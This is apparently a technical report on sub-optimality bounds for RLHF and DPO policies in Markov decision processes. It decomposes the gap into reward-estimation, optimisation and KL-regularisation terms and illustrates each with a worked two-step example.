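# Sub-optimality bounds for policies learned from human feedback in Markov decision processes

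## The learning problem and the gap to be bounded

Methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a decision-making system, such as a robot, a recommender or a language model, on people's judgements of behaviour. They suit tasks where no one can write down a reliable score in advance. People compare two pieces of behaviour, or act while someone records their choices, and an algorithm uses these data to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Because the data are finite and noisy, the policy usually performs worse than the best possible one. A sub-optimality bound is a proven upper limit on this shortfall, expressed in terms of quantities such as the number of comparisons and the length of the task.

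The theory is simplest when decisions are independent. In a sequence of dependent decisions, a mistake at the first step changes the situations that follow, and misjudging a later reward can lead to a poor early choice. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP).

### The decision problem

A finite-horizon MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed number of steps per episode $H$, called the horizon. At step $h$ the decision-maker sees a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1. The next state is then drawn from the transition probabilities $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. We assume that every episode starts in the same state $s_1$. This loses no generality, because a random start can be modelled by adding one step at the beginning.

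The record of one episode, $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$, is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its return $r(\tau)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ of each action at each step and state. The derivations need four functions of a policy:

- The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from step $h$ to the end, starting in $s$ and following $\pi$.
- The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards.
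- The advantage $\mathrm{Adv}_h^\pi(s,a)=Q_h^\pi(s,a)-V_h^\pi(s)$ is what action $a$ gains over the policy's own average choice.
- The visitation distribution $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that a person watching $\pi$ at step $h$ finds it in state $s$ taking action $a$.

The Bellman equations tie the first two together. With $V_{H+1}^\pi=0$,

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_h^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

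One can therefore compute all values by starting at the last step and working backwards. The expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi)=V_1^\pi(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

The second expression will be important because it shows that an error in the reward for one state and action affects a policy's expected return only in proportion to how often the policy visits that state and action. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$, and $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $\mathrm{Adv}^*$ are its value, action-value and advantage functions. At least one optimal policy is deterministic. These are the standard definitions, as given in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). Most of that book assumes the learner knows the rewards, but a learner that relies on human feedback does not.

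In the discounted version, the episode never ends, and the same rewards and transitions apply at every step. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, and no value can exceed it.

### A running example

The following problem has two steps and no randomness. The agent first chooses between two actions, L and R. L leads to state A and R leads to state B, and each state offers a better and a worse action.

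| Step | State | Action | True reward | Leads to | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | L | 0.5 | A | 0.4 |
| 1 | start | R | 0.3 | B | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | better | 0.5 | end | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | worse | 0.2 | end | 0.2 |
| 2 | B | better | 0.4 | end | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | worse | 0.2 | end | 0.2 |

Working backwards with the true rewards gives $V_2^*(\text{A})=0.5$ and $V_2^*(\text{B})=0.4$, so $Q_1^*(\text{start},\text{L})=0.5+0.5=1.0$ and $Q_1^*(\text{start},\text{R})=0.3+0.4=0.7$. The best policy goes left, takes the better action in A and earns 1.0. The advantage of R at the start is $-0.3$. The last column of the table, where no estimate is off by more than 0.1, will be used once there is a policy to judge.

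### Three kinds of human feedback

In the most common arrangement a person sees two trajectories from the same start and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^0$ with probability

$$\Pr(\tau^1\succ\tau^0)=\sigma\big(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two trajectories have equal returns, the person is equally likely to choose either one, and the choice of the higher-return trajectory becomes nearly certain as the difference grows. In the example, the best trajectory through A returns 1.0 and the best one through B returns 0.7. A person who follows the model picks the first with probability $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.574$, so a single answer carries little information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bases its analysis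 on this model. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any increasing function in place of $\sigma$. It also lets the reward depend on the trajectory as a whole, in which case the best policy may have to depend on the entire history. Below, a trajectory's reward is always the sum of the rewards at each step.

People can also compare two actions in a single state. A model of such answers has to assume something about how the person accounts for the future. Both groups suppose that the person judges by $Q^*$:

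$$\Pr(a^1\succ a^0\mid s)=\sigma\big(Q_h^*(s,a^1)-Q_h^*(s,a^0)\big).$$

Since $V_h^*(s)$ is the same for both actions, the difference of Q-values is also a difference of advantages. A labeller asked about L and R answers as if comparing 1.0 with 0.7, although the immediate rewards are 0.5 and 0.3. This is demanding, because the labeller must know how well an optimal agent would do from each state onward. When $H=1$, there are no later steps to judge, so both kinds of comparison coincide. Work on language models usually makes this simplification (a "contextual bandit"), treating the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action.

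The third kind of data records only what someone did, with no comparisons. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, model it using dynamic discrete choice, which comes from econometrics. The person attaches a value $Q(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$, adds random noise and takes the action with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. This $Q$ depends on the person's own noisy future choices and on a personal discount that reflects short-sightedness, so it is not $Q^*$. In the example, someone who ignores the future goes left with probability $\sigma(0.5-0.3)\approx0.550$. Someone who counts the future in full goes left with probability of about 0.565, slightly below the 0.574 above, because this person expects to keep making noisy choices in A and B.

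Zhu and colleagues also consider an older model of behaviour, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person chooses a whole trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The example's four trajectories have returns of 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, so the person chooses the best one about 32% of the time.

### Why comparisons identify only differences

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between returns. Adding 5 to every return changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal the shift. In the one-step setting, the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

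With several steps, there is even more freedom in the reward. Lowering the reward of L by 0.1 and raising both rewards in A by 0.1 leaves the returns of all four trajectories unchanged. This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward $r$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$ with $r+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only those at the two ends. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats two rewards related in this way as equivalent, relying on a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that both have the same optimal policy.

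*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that even perfect knowledge of the preference probabilities between trajectories from the initial states determines rewards only up to shaping whose potential is constant over those states and changes to transitions that no trajectory can reach. Comparisons between fragments that begin and end anywhere determine every reward except those of impossible transitions. Noise in people's answers helps, because the frequency of "wrong" answers shows how large the difference in return is. A person who always picked the higher return would reveal only the ranking. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that observed behaviour similarly determines rewards only up to potential shaping and changes in places the optimal policy never visits.

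A learner can still find a good policy, because the undetermined part does not affect which policy is best. But the error of the estimated reward has no definite size until some convention fixes the free constants. Zhu and colleagues require the coefficients of their linear reward to sum to zero. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward of a reference set of trajectories. Li and colleagues assume that one particular action has value zero in every state. If the person discounts the future and the learner does not, this assumption has to be true, not just a convention, because shifting the values in one state changes the total return of some policies more than others. In the running example the learner has already fixed these constants, so the error of each estimate has a definite size.

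### From feedback to a policy

The two-stage method first fits a reward function $\hat r$, normally the one under which the recorded answers are most likely. It then searches for a policy with a high estimated return that stays near a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between two distributions, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero when they agree and grows when $p$ puts weight where $q$ puts little. The penalised objective is

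$$J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big],$$

and the learner maximises it with $\hat r$ in place of the true reward. The temperature $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Some theory leaves the penalty out. Zhu and colleagues study policies that maximise an estimated reward, or a cautious version of it, and they list the full fine-tuning procedure among the open questions.

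Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistician's point of view, accordingly classes it as a one-stage method. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

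$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and $Z(x)$ drops out, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a preference probability that depends on the policy alone, and DPO picks the policy under which the recorded preferences are most likely.

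Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The log-ratios add up along the answer, and the optimal value of the starting state cancels where $Z(x)$ did before. This derivation relies on deterministic transitions. If transitions were random, the values of the intermediate states would no longer cancel exactly, and the inferred reward would partly reflect chance. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) also assume deterministic transitions when they extend their comparison of the two methods to MDPs in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*.

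### The two gaps

The sub-optimality gap of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi).$$

Both terms use the true reward, so nobody can read the gap off the training data. It lies between 0 and $H$.

In the running example, suppose the learner maximises its estimated return without a penalty. The best route through A appears to be worth $0.4+0.4=0.8$, and the best route through B $0.4+0.5=0.9$. The learner therefore goes right, takes the better action in B and earns 0.7, which leaves a gap of 0.3. The four errors of 0.1, all in B's favour, add up to more than A's true lead of 0.3. A policy that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin in every state does slightly better, earning 0.725 on average.

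The definition varies slightly between papers. Zhan and colleagues measure the shortfall against any target policy, which need not be optimal. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the penalised objective in a discounted MDP and takes the largest shortfall over all starting states, which is at least as large as the average over any distribution of starting states.

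The regularised gap replaces the return by the penalised objective throughout:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)=J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ maximises $J_\beta$ under the true reward. Nika and colleagues set the two definitions side by side. They judge both RLHF and DPO by the ordinary gap, even though both methods aim at the regularised one, and so have to account for the difference.

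To see that the two can differ, suppose the reference policy in the example chooses each of the two actions with probability $1/2$ in every state, and let $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | Expected return | Sub-optimality gap | Penalised objective | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy $\pi^*$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Penalised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Learner's policy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

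The optimal policy always takes one action where the reference policy takes each of the two half the time. This adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ of divergence per step, for a total penalty of 0.14 after multiplying by $\beta$. The penalised optimum reduces this penalty by occasionally taking worse actions, which lowers its true return by 0.03. This 0.03 loss remains even when a theorem guarantees that the regularised gap tends to zero.

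### What "with probability at least 1−δ" means

Most bounds guarantee that the gap is at most some number with probability at least $1-\delta$. This probability is over the dataset, because collecting data again would produce different trajectories and answers, and hence a different policy. If someone repeated the data collection and learning many times with $\delta=0.05$, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. In the rest, the theorem gives only the trivial bound, $H$. The probability does not include the randomness of a single episode, because $J$ is already an average over episodes.

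The same bound can also be stated as a sample complexity, the smallest number of samples that brings the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. Chen and colleagues work mainly with this form.

Requiring higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly. Zhu and colleagues prove bounds proportional to $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features in the reward and $n$ the number of comparisons. Going from $\delta=0.05$ to $\delta=0.001$ raises $\log(1/\delta)$ only from 3.0 to 6.9. Proofs often need several high-probability statements to hold at once, for instance one for each step. If each of $H$ statements fails with probability at most $\delta/H$, all of them hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, which adds a $\log H$ term inside the bound. A high-probability bound also implies a bound on the average, since a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability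 $1-\delta$ implies a mean gap of at most $\varepsilon+\delta H$.

In the running example, "every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth" is the sort of event that a theorem about estimation guarantees with probability $1-\delta$, and its consequences for the policy follow by arithmetic. The guarantee assumes that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, the chance of failure may exceed $\delta$.

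### Letters with more than one meaning

From here on, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\beta$ the temperature of the KL penalty, $H$ the number of rewards in an episode and $n$ the number of comparisons. Other papers use some of these symbols differently, most confusingly $\gamma$. Zhu and colleagues use it for the smallest slope of the preference curve, $1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, where $L$ and $B$ limit the size of the features and of the coefficients. The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 where two options are equally good and about 0.007 where they differ by 5. A problem is harder in their bounds when $\gamma$ is small, but a discounted MDP is harder when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so a reader who confuses the two gets the dependence backwards. Li and colleagues use $\gamma$ for the own discount factor of the human whose choices they observe.

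Other symbols also change meaning between papers. Zhan and colleagues write $\kappa$ for one over the smallest slope, and this report does the same from here on. In the RLHF chapter of Chen and colleagues, $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to an answer. The letter $\beta$ is a tuning constant in the algorithm of Li and colleagues, and an exponent in one of Zhan and colleagues' assumptions. Nika and colleagues write $\mu$ for the reference policy, while Zhan and colleagues use it for the distribution of the data. Zhu and colleagues number the steps from 0 to $H$, so their sums contain $H+1$ rewards.

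## Splitting the gap into terms

A learned policy can be suboptimal for several reasons at once. The estimated reward is wrong, the search for a good policy may stop too early, and the KL penalty shifts the policy away from the true optimum. Proofs of upper bounds first separate these causes by adding and subtracting intermediate values until each remaining difference has a single cause. They then bound each difference.

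### Swapping the reward

Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the expected return of $\pi$ computed with the estimated reward $\hat r$ and the true transitions. Adding and subtracting $\hat J(\pi^*)$ and $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ gives the reward-swap identity:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{optimal-policy term}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{planning shortfall}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learned-policy term}}.$$

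The optimal-policy and learned-policy terms each compare one policy under two rewards, so they contain only reward error. The planning shortfall compares two policies under one reward. If the learner maximises $\hat J$ exactly, this shortfall is zero or negative, so it is dropped in proofs.

By the visitation formula for the expected return, a policy's reward error is

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\big(r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\big).$$

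For the learner without a penalty in the running example, the optimal-policy term is $1.0-0.8=0.2$, the planning shortfall is $0.8-0.9=-0.1$ and the learned-policy term is $0.9-0.7=0.2$. These add up to the gap of 0.3. Dropping the negative term in a proof gives a bound of 0.4.

The learned-policy term is harder to bound. The optimal policy does not depend on the data, so its term averages reward errors over a fixed distribution, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The learned policy depends on the same errors the term measures, because the learner chose it for its high estimated return. Suppose two actions are equally good, and independent fair coins decide whether each estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the learner picks the action with the higher estimate, and at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four. The estimate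 of the chosen action is therefore 0.05 too high on average.

A proof can deal with this by bounding the error for every policy the learner might have chosen, which requires data about all of them. Another way is to change the learner, as Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) do in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They score each policy by its lowest value over all rewards and transition models that fit the data well. If the true reward and transition model are among these candidates, no policy's score exceeds its true value, so the learned-policy term is at most zero. The chosen policy has the highest score, so the planning shortfall is also at most zero. Only the optimal-policy term remains, and it is larger than before because the scores are deliberately low.

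### Why comparisons need a baseline

Comparisons reveal only differences between returns, so no amount of comparison data can bound either term on its own. This is a problem for proofs that bound the terms separately. In the running example, raising the estimates for L and R by 1 changes neither the learner's policy nor any predicted preference. But for the learner without a penalty, it lowers the optimal-policy term from 0.2 to −0.8 and raises the learned-policy term from 0.2 to 1.2.

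The remedy is to subtract the same reward error under some baseline policy $\pi_0$ from the optimal-policy term and add it to the learned-policy term:

$$\big[(J-\hat J)(\pi^*)-(J-\hat J)(\pi_0)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[(J-\hat J)(\pi_0)-(J-\hat J)(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The sum is unchanged, but any constant added to all returns now cancels inside each bracket. In the example, the baseline can be the fair-coin policy. Its return is 0.725 under both the true rewards and the original estimates, so its reward error is zero and subtracting it changes neither term. After the shift, its reward error is −1, and subtracting it restores both terms to 0.2.

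*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy that generated the compared trajectories as the baseline. Each reward-error bracket then becomes an average over pairs of trajectories in which one member comes from that policy. Maximum-likelihood theory bounds the error in return differences for pairs where both members come from the data. The bound must then be extended to pairs where one member comes from the optimal or the learned policy, and this step depends on coverage.

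A proof can also keep the two reward-error terms together. Their sum is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)-d_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\big),$$

from which constants cancel automatically, because both visitation distributions sum to one at every step. Nika and colleagues take this route for the one-step problem, with the penalised optimum in place of $\pi^*$. Their proof needs one more pair of differences, because the learner tunes its policy on the prompts in the dataset and the gap is an average over the whole distribution of prompts. This adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

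### Optimisation error

So far the learner has solved its own maximisation problem exactly. Real training stops after a finite number of updates. The optimisation error is the difference between the best attainable value of the learner's own objective and the value that training reaches. More computation can reduce this error without any new human answers.

Nika and colleagues calculate this error for linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to a normalising constant. After $t$ updates in each stage, two-stage RLHF has an extra error of order $(1-1/n)^t+e^{-t}/\beta$, and DPO has one of order $\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$. Both shrink exponentially in $t$, but more slowly for larger datasets. Leaving constants aside, with 10,000 comparisons it takes about 10,000 updates to shrink $(1-1/n)^t$ by a factor of 2.7, and about 100,000 to shrink DPO's $(1-\beta/n)^t$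 by the same factor at $\beta=0.1$.

If the learner maximises a penalised objective, the planning shortfall in the reward-swap identity includes the effect of the penalty as well as optimisation error. The penalty can favour a policy that has a lower estimated return but stays closer to the reference policy, so the shortfall can be positive even when the optimisation is perfect. The penalty's effect must be removed before the shortfall can measure optimisation error alone.

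### Separating the penalty

Let $K(\pi)$ be the expected total KL divergence from the reference policy over an episode, so that $J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)$. The most direct split passes through the penalised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the regularisation error, which remains even with unlimited data. With exact optimisation, the second bracket comes entirely from estimation error. It can be negative because $\pi^*_\beta$ does not maximise the true return. For example, a learner that estimates every reward at twice its true value behaves as if the temperature were half as large, and usually achieves a higher true return than $\pi^*_\beta$.

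This possibility makes the second bracket awkward to bound directly. Nika and colleagues therefore split the gap into the regularised gap, which is never negative, and a discrepancy term $D$:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)+D(\hat\pi).$$

The reward-swap identity also holds for the regularised gap, with $J_\beta$ in place of $J$ and $\pi^*_\beta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The penalty cancels from both reward-error terms because each term evaluates the same policy under two rewards. The planning shortfall is now at most zero if the learner maximises its penalised objective exactly.

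Writing out the definitions of the two gaps gives

$$D(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\big]+\beta\big[K(\pi^*_\beta)-K(\hat\pi)\big],$$

and this leads to bounds on both sides:

$$\beta\big[K(\pi^*_\beta)-K(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;D(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\beta\big[K(\pi^*)-K(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The lower bound holds because $\pi^*$ has at least as high a true return as $\pi^*_\beta$. For the upper bound, $\pi^*_\beta$ has at least as high a penalised value as $\pi^*$, which rearranges to $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\le\beta[K(\pi^*)-K(\pi^*_\beta)]$. The terms in $K(\pi^*_\beta)$ then cancel.

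Nika and colleagues state these inequalities for one-step problems, but the argument uses no property of the KL divergence and also works in an MDP. Their extension to deterministic MDPs splits the gap in the same way but uses a different penalty, the divergence between the two policies' discounted visitation distributions.

Because $K(\hat\pi)$ cannot be negative, $D$ is at most $\beta K(\pi^*)$, and many published bounds contain this simpler expression. The section on the cost of the KL penalty covers how large $\beta K(\pi^*)$ can get. $D$ can also be negative. For example, the learner without a penalty has a gap of 0.30 and a regularised gap of 0.31, so $D = -0.01$.

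### The running example in full

The learner in the example now uses the penalty, with the same uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. In a final state, the penalised optimum takes the better action with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. After the penalty, the state is worth $\beta\log\big(\tfrac12e^{r_1/\beta}+\tfrac12e^{r_2/\beta}\big)$. Adding this value to the first-step reward gives the values of L and R, and applying the same logistic formula to their difference gives the probability of each first choice.

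| | Penalised optimum (true rewards) | Learned policy (estimated rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better action in A | $\sigma(3)=0.953$ | $\sigma(2)=0.881$ |
| Probability of the better action in B | $\sigma(2)=0.881$ | $\sigma(3)=0.953$ |
| Value of A after the penalty | 0.436 | 0.343 |
| Value of B after the penalty | 0.343 | 0.436 |
| Value of L minus value of R | $0.936-0.643=0.292$ | $0.743-0.836=-0.092$ |
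| Probability of L | $\sigma(2.92)=0.949$ | $\sigma(-0.92)=0.285$ |
| True expected reward in A | 0.486 | 0.464 |
| True expected reward in B | 0.376 | 0.391 |

The true returns follow from the last three rows, here with one more decimal place:

$$J(\pi^*_\beta)=0.9489\,(0.5+0.4858)+0.0511\,(0.3+0.3762)=0.970,$$

$$J(\hat\pi)=0.2846\,(0.5+0.4642)+0.7154\,(0.3+0.3905)=0.768.$$

The optimal policy earns 1.000, so the gap is 0.232. Of this, $1.000-0.970=0.030$ is regularisation error and $0.970-0.768=0.202$ is estimation error.

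For the other split, the penalties $\beta K$ are 0.139 for the optimal policy, 0.098 for the penalised optimum and 0.055 for the learned policy. Under the true reward, the penalised value is 0.871 for the penalised optimum and 0.714 for the learned policy. The regularised gap is therefore 0.158, and the discrepancy is $0.232-0.158=0.074$. The discrepancy lies between 0.044 and 0.084 by the inequalities above.

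The three ways of cutting the same gap give the following pieces, which add up to 0.232 apart from rounding.

| Split | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Through the penalised optimum | regularisation error 0.030, estimation error 0.202 |
| Through the regularised gap | regularised gap 0.158, discrepancy 0.074 |
| Reward swap without the penalty | optimal-policy term 0.200, planning shortfall −0.055, learned-policy term 0.086 |

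The regularised gap is smaller than the estimation error because the learned policy stays closer to the reference policy than the penalised optimum does. This closeness reduces the learned policy's penalty but does not increase its true return. A small regularised gap can therefore accompany a larger loss of true return, and the discrepancy term accounts for the difference.

### How papers cut and name the terms

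Chang and colleagues study an algorithm that starts some training episodes from states in the dataset's trajectories, so the policy does not have to find those states by itself. Their bound has three named parts: reward estimation error, error in estimating Q-functions, and optimisation error. With $T$ policy updates, $n$ comparisons and returns of at most $r_{\max}$, it reads

$$\big(\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{near}}}\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}+2H\sqrt{C_{\text{step}}}\,\varepsilon_{Q}+\Big(\frac{2H^{3/2}r_{\max}\log C_{\text{step}}}{\sqrt T}+\beta H\log C_{\text{step}}\Big).$$

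$C_{\text{traj}}$ measures coverage of the target policy per trajectory, $C_{\text{step}}$ measures it per state-action pair, and $C_{\text{near}}$ measures coverage of all policies within a certain KL distance of the reference policy. The reward error $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt n$.

Chang and colleagues call the last bracket optimisation error, but only its first half vanishes as training continues. The other half, $\beta H\log C_{\text{step}}$, is an upper limit on the sub-optimality caused by the KL penalty, and it remains however much computation is used. Nika and colleagues use "optimisation error" for a different quantity.

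The parts also depend on one another. More updates or a smaller $\beta$ reduce the last bracket but increase $C_{\text{near}}$, because they let the policy move further from the reference policy. In the appendix, the algorithm divides its unlabelled trajectories among the $T$ updates, which increases the Q-function error by a factor of $\sqrt T$. The main theorem omits this factor, and the version that includes it is safer to use.

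Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cut the gap around a second reward function. In each round $t$ of their method, APPO, an adversary picks a reward $r^t$ that makes the current policy $\pi^t$ look poor relative to the policy that produced the data. It pays a penalty if $r^t$ strays from the fitted reward $\hat r$. The policy then improves against $r^t$. Let $\Delta_r(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ under reward $r$ minus the return of the data policy under the same reward. The split is

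$$\underbrace{\Delta_{r-\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\Delta_{\hat r-r^t}(\pi^*)+\Delta_{r^t}(\pi^t)-\Delta_{r}(\pi^t)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{J_{r^t}(\pi^*)-J_{r^t}(\pi^t)}_{\text{policy-update regret}},$$

where $r$ without a hat is the true reward and $J_{r^t}$ is the return under $r^t$. The regret is what the sequence of policies loses, on average over the rounds, against the optimal policy under the changing rewards. It falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

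Here "optimisation error" has a third meaning, which is how well the adversary solves its own problem. This term also covers the difficult comparison of the learned policy under two rewards. The adversary could have picked the true reward, so apart from approximation error, $r^t$ can overstate the value of the current policy by at most the penalty for picking the true reward. That penalty measures how far $\hat r$ is from the true reward, so the optimisation error includes some estimation error. There is no regularisation term because Kang and Oh's final objective has no KL penalty towards a reference policy.

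When the transitions are also unknown, a proof must swap both the transitions and the reward, and the order matters. Let $J_{P,r}$ be the return with transitions $P$ and reward $r$, and let hats mark the pessimistic estimates. Pace and colleagues use two different orders for the optimal policy. If people compare recorded trajectories, the split is

$$\underbrace{\big(J_{P,\hat r}-J_{\hat P,\hat r}\big)}_{\text{transition term}}+\underbrace{\big(J_{P,r}-J_{P,\hat r}\big)}_{\text{reward term}},$$

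and if people compare trajectories simulated with the learned transition model, it is

$$\underbrace{\big(J_{P,r}-J_{\hat P,r}\big)}_{\text{transition term}}+\underbrace{\big(J_{\hat P,r}-J_{\hat P,\hat r}\big)}_{\text{reward term}}.$$

The second ordering measures reward error inside the learned model, which also generates the simulated comparisons, so the resulting bound has no coverage factor for rewards.

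A small example from their appendix shows how much the order can change the terms. The best action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The pessimistic model lowers this probability to 0.1, and the pessimistic reward is 0 in both states. The total difference is 0.8. With the first order, the reward term is 0.8 and the transition term is 0. With the second, the reward term is 0.1 and the transition term is 0.7.

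Pace and colleagues use the same example to show that errors can offset each other. A learner that knows the true reward avoids the best action because that action's transitions are so uncertain, and ends up with a gap of 0.4. A learner that is also pessimistic about the reward rates the two actions equally and may pick the best one by luck. A large transition term therefore does not imply a large gap.

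In Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, a person watches the predicted path of, say, a simulated car and takes over when it is heading for trouble. The algorithm records that the person preferred their own action to the agent's. It then copies this preference to the next $L$ predicted states, as if the person would make the same correction there. Cai and colleagues bound the gap using three quantities:

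- The state distribution shift is the distance between the states the agent visits and those in the preference data.
- The label error is the distance between the recorded pairs of actions and the pairs that would be right in those states.
- The optimisation error is what remains from imperfect training.

A small $L$ leaves out risky states, and a large $L$ copies corrections to states where they no longer fit. The gap here is the shortfall against the human, not the optimal policy, so comparing it with the other bounds requires adding $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{human}})$, which could be the largest term if the person drives badly.

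### Propagation and double counting

An early error can affect everything that follows, but none of these splits has a separate term for this propagation. It usually appears as a factor that multiplies estimation error. If every reward estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, each of the two reward-error terms is at most $H\varepsilon$, because the visitation probabilities sum to one at each of the $H$ steps. With exact planning and no penalty, the gap is then at most $2H\varepsilon$, or 0.4 in the running example. The factor $2H$ in the bound of Chang and colleagues arises similarly. They bound the Q-function error at a randomly chosen step, multiply by $H$ to cover all steps, and double the result because the error counts once for the target policy and once for the current one. A later section uses Bellman errors to track propagation from step to step.

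The running example also shows why propagation is hard to separate into its own term. If the learner knew the true second-step rewards and had errors only at the first step, its estimation error would be 0.072. With errors only at the second step, it would be 0.075. With errors at both steps, it is 0.202, which is more than the sum of the two, 0.147. With either set of errors alone, the learner is still more likely to choose L, but with both it is more likely to choose R. There is no unique way to divide the extra loss between the two steps.

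Double counting arises when a bound combines terms from different splits. Adding the regularisation error of 0.030 to the regularised gap and the discrepancy gives 0.262, which counts the 0.030 twice because the discrepancy already includes it. Adding a "propagation error" to the 0.202 would count that error twice, since the 0.202 already includes it. Multiplying an error bound for whole-trajectory returns by $H$ is a similar mistake, because the bound already sums over the steps. In the example, per-step errors of 0.1 become trajectory errors of at most 0.2, and another factor of 2 would turn these into 0.4.

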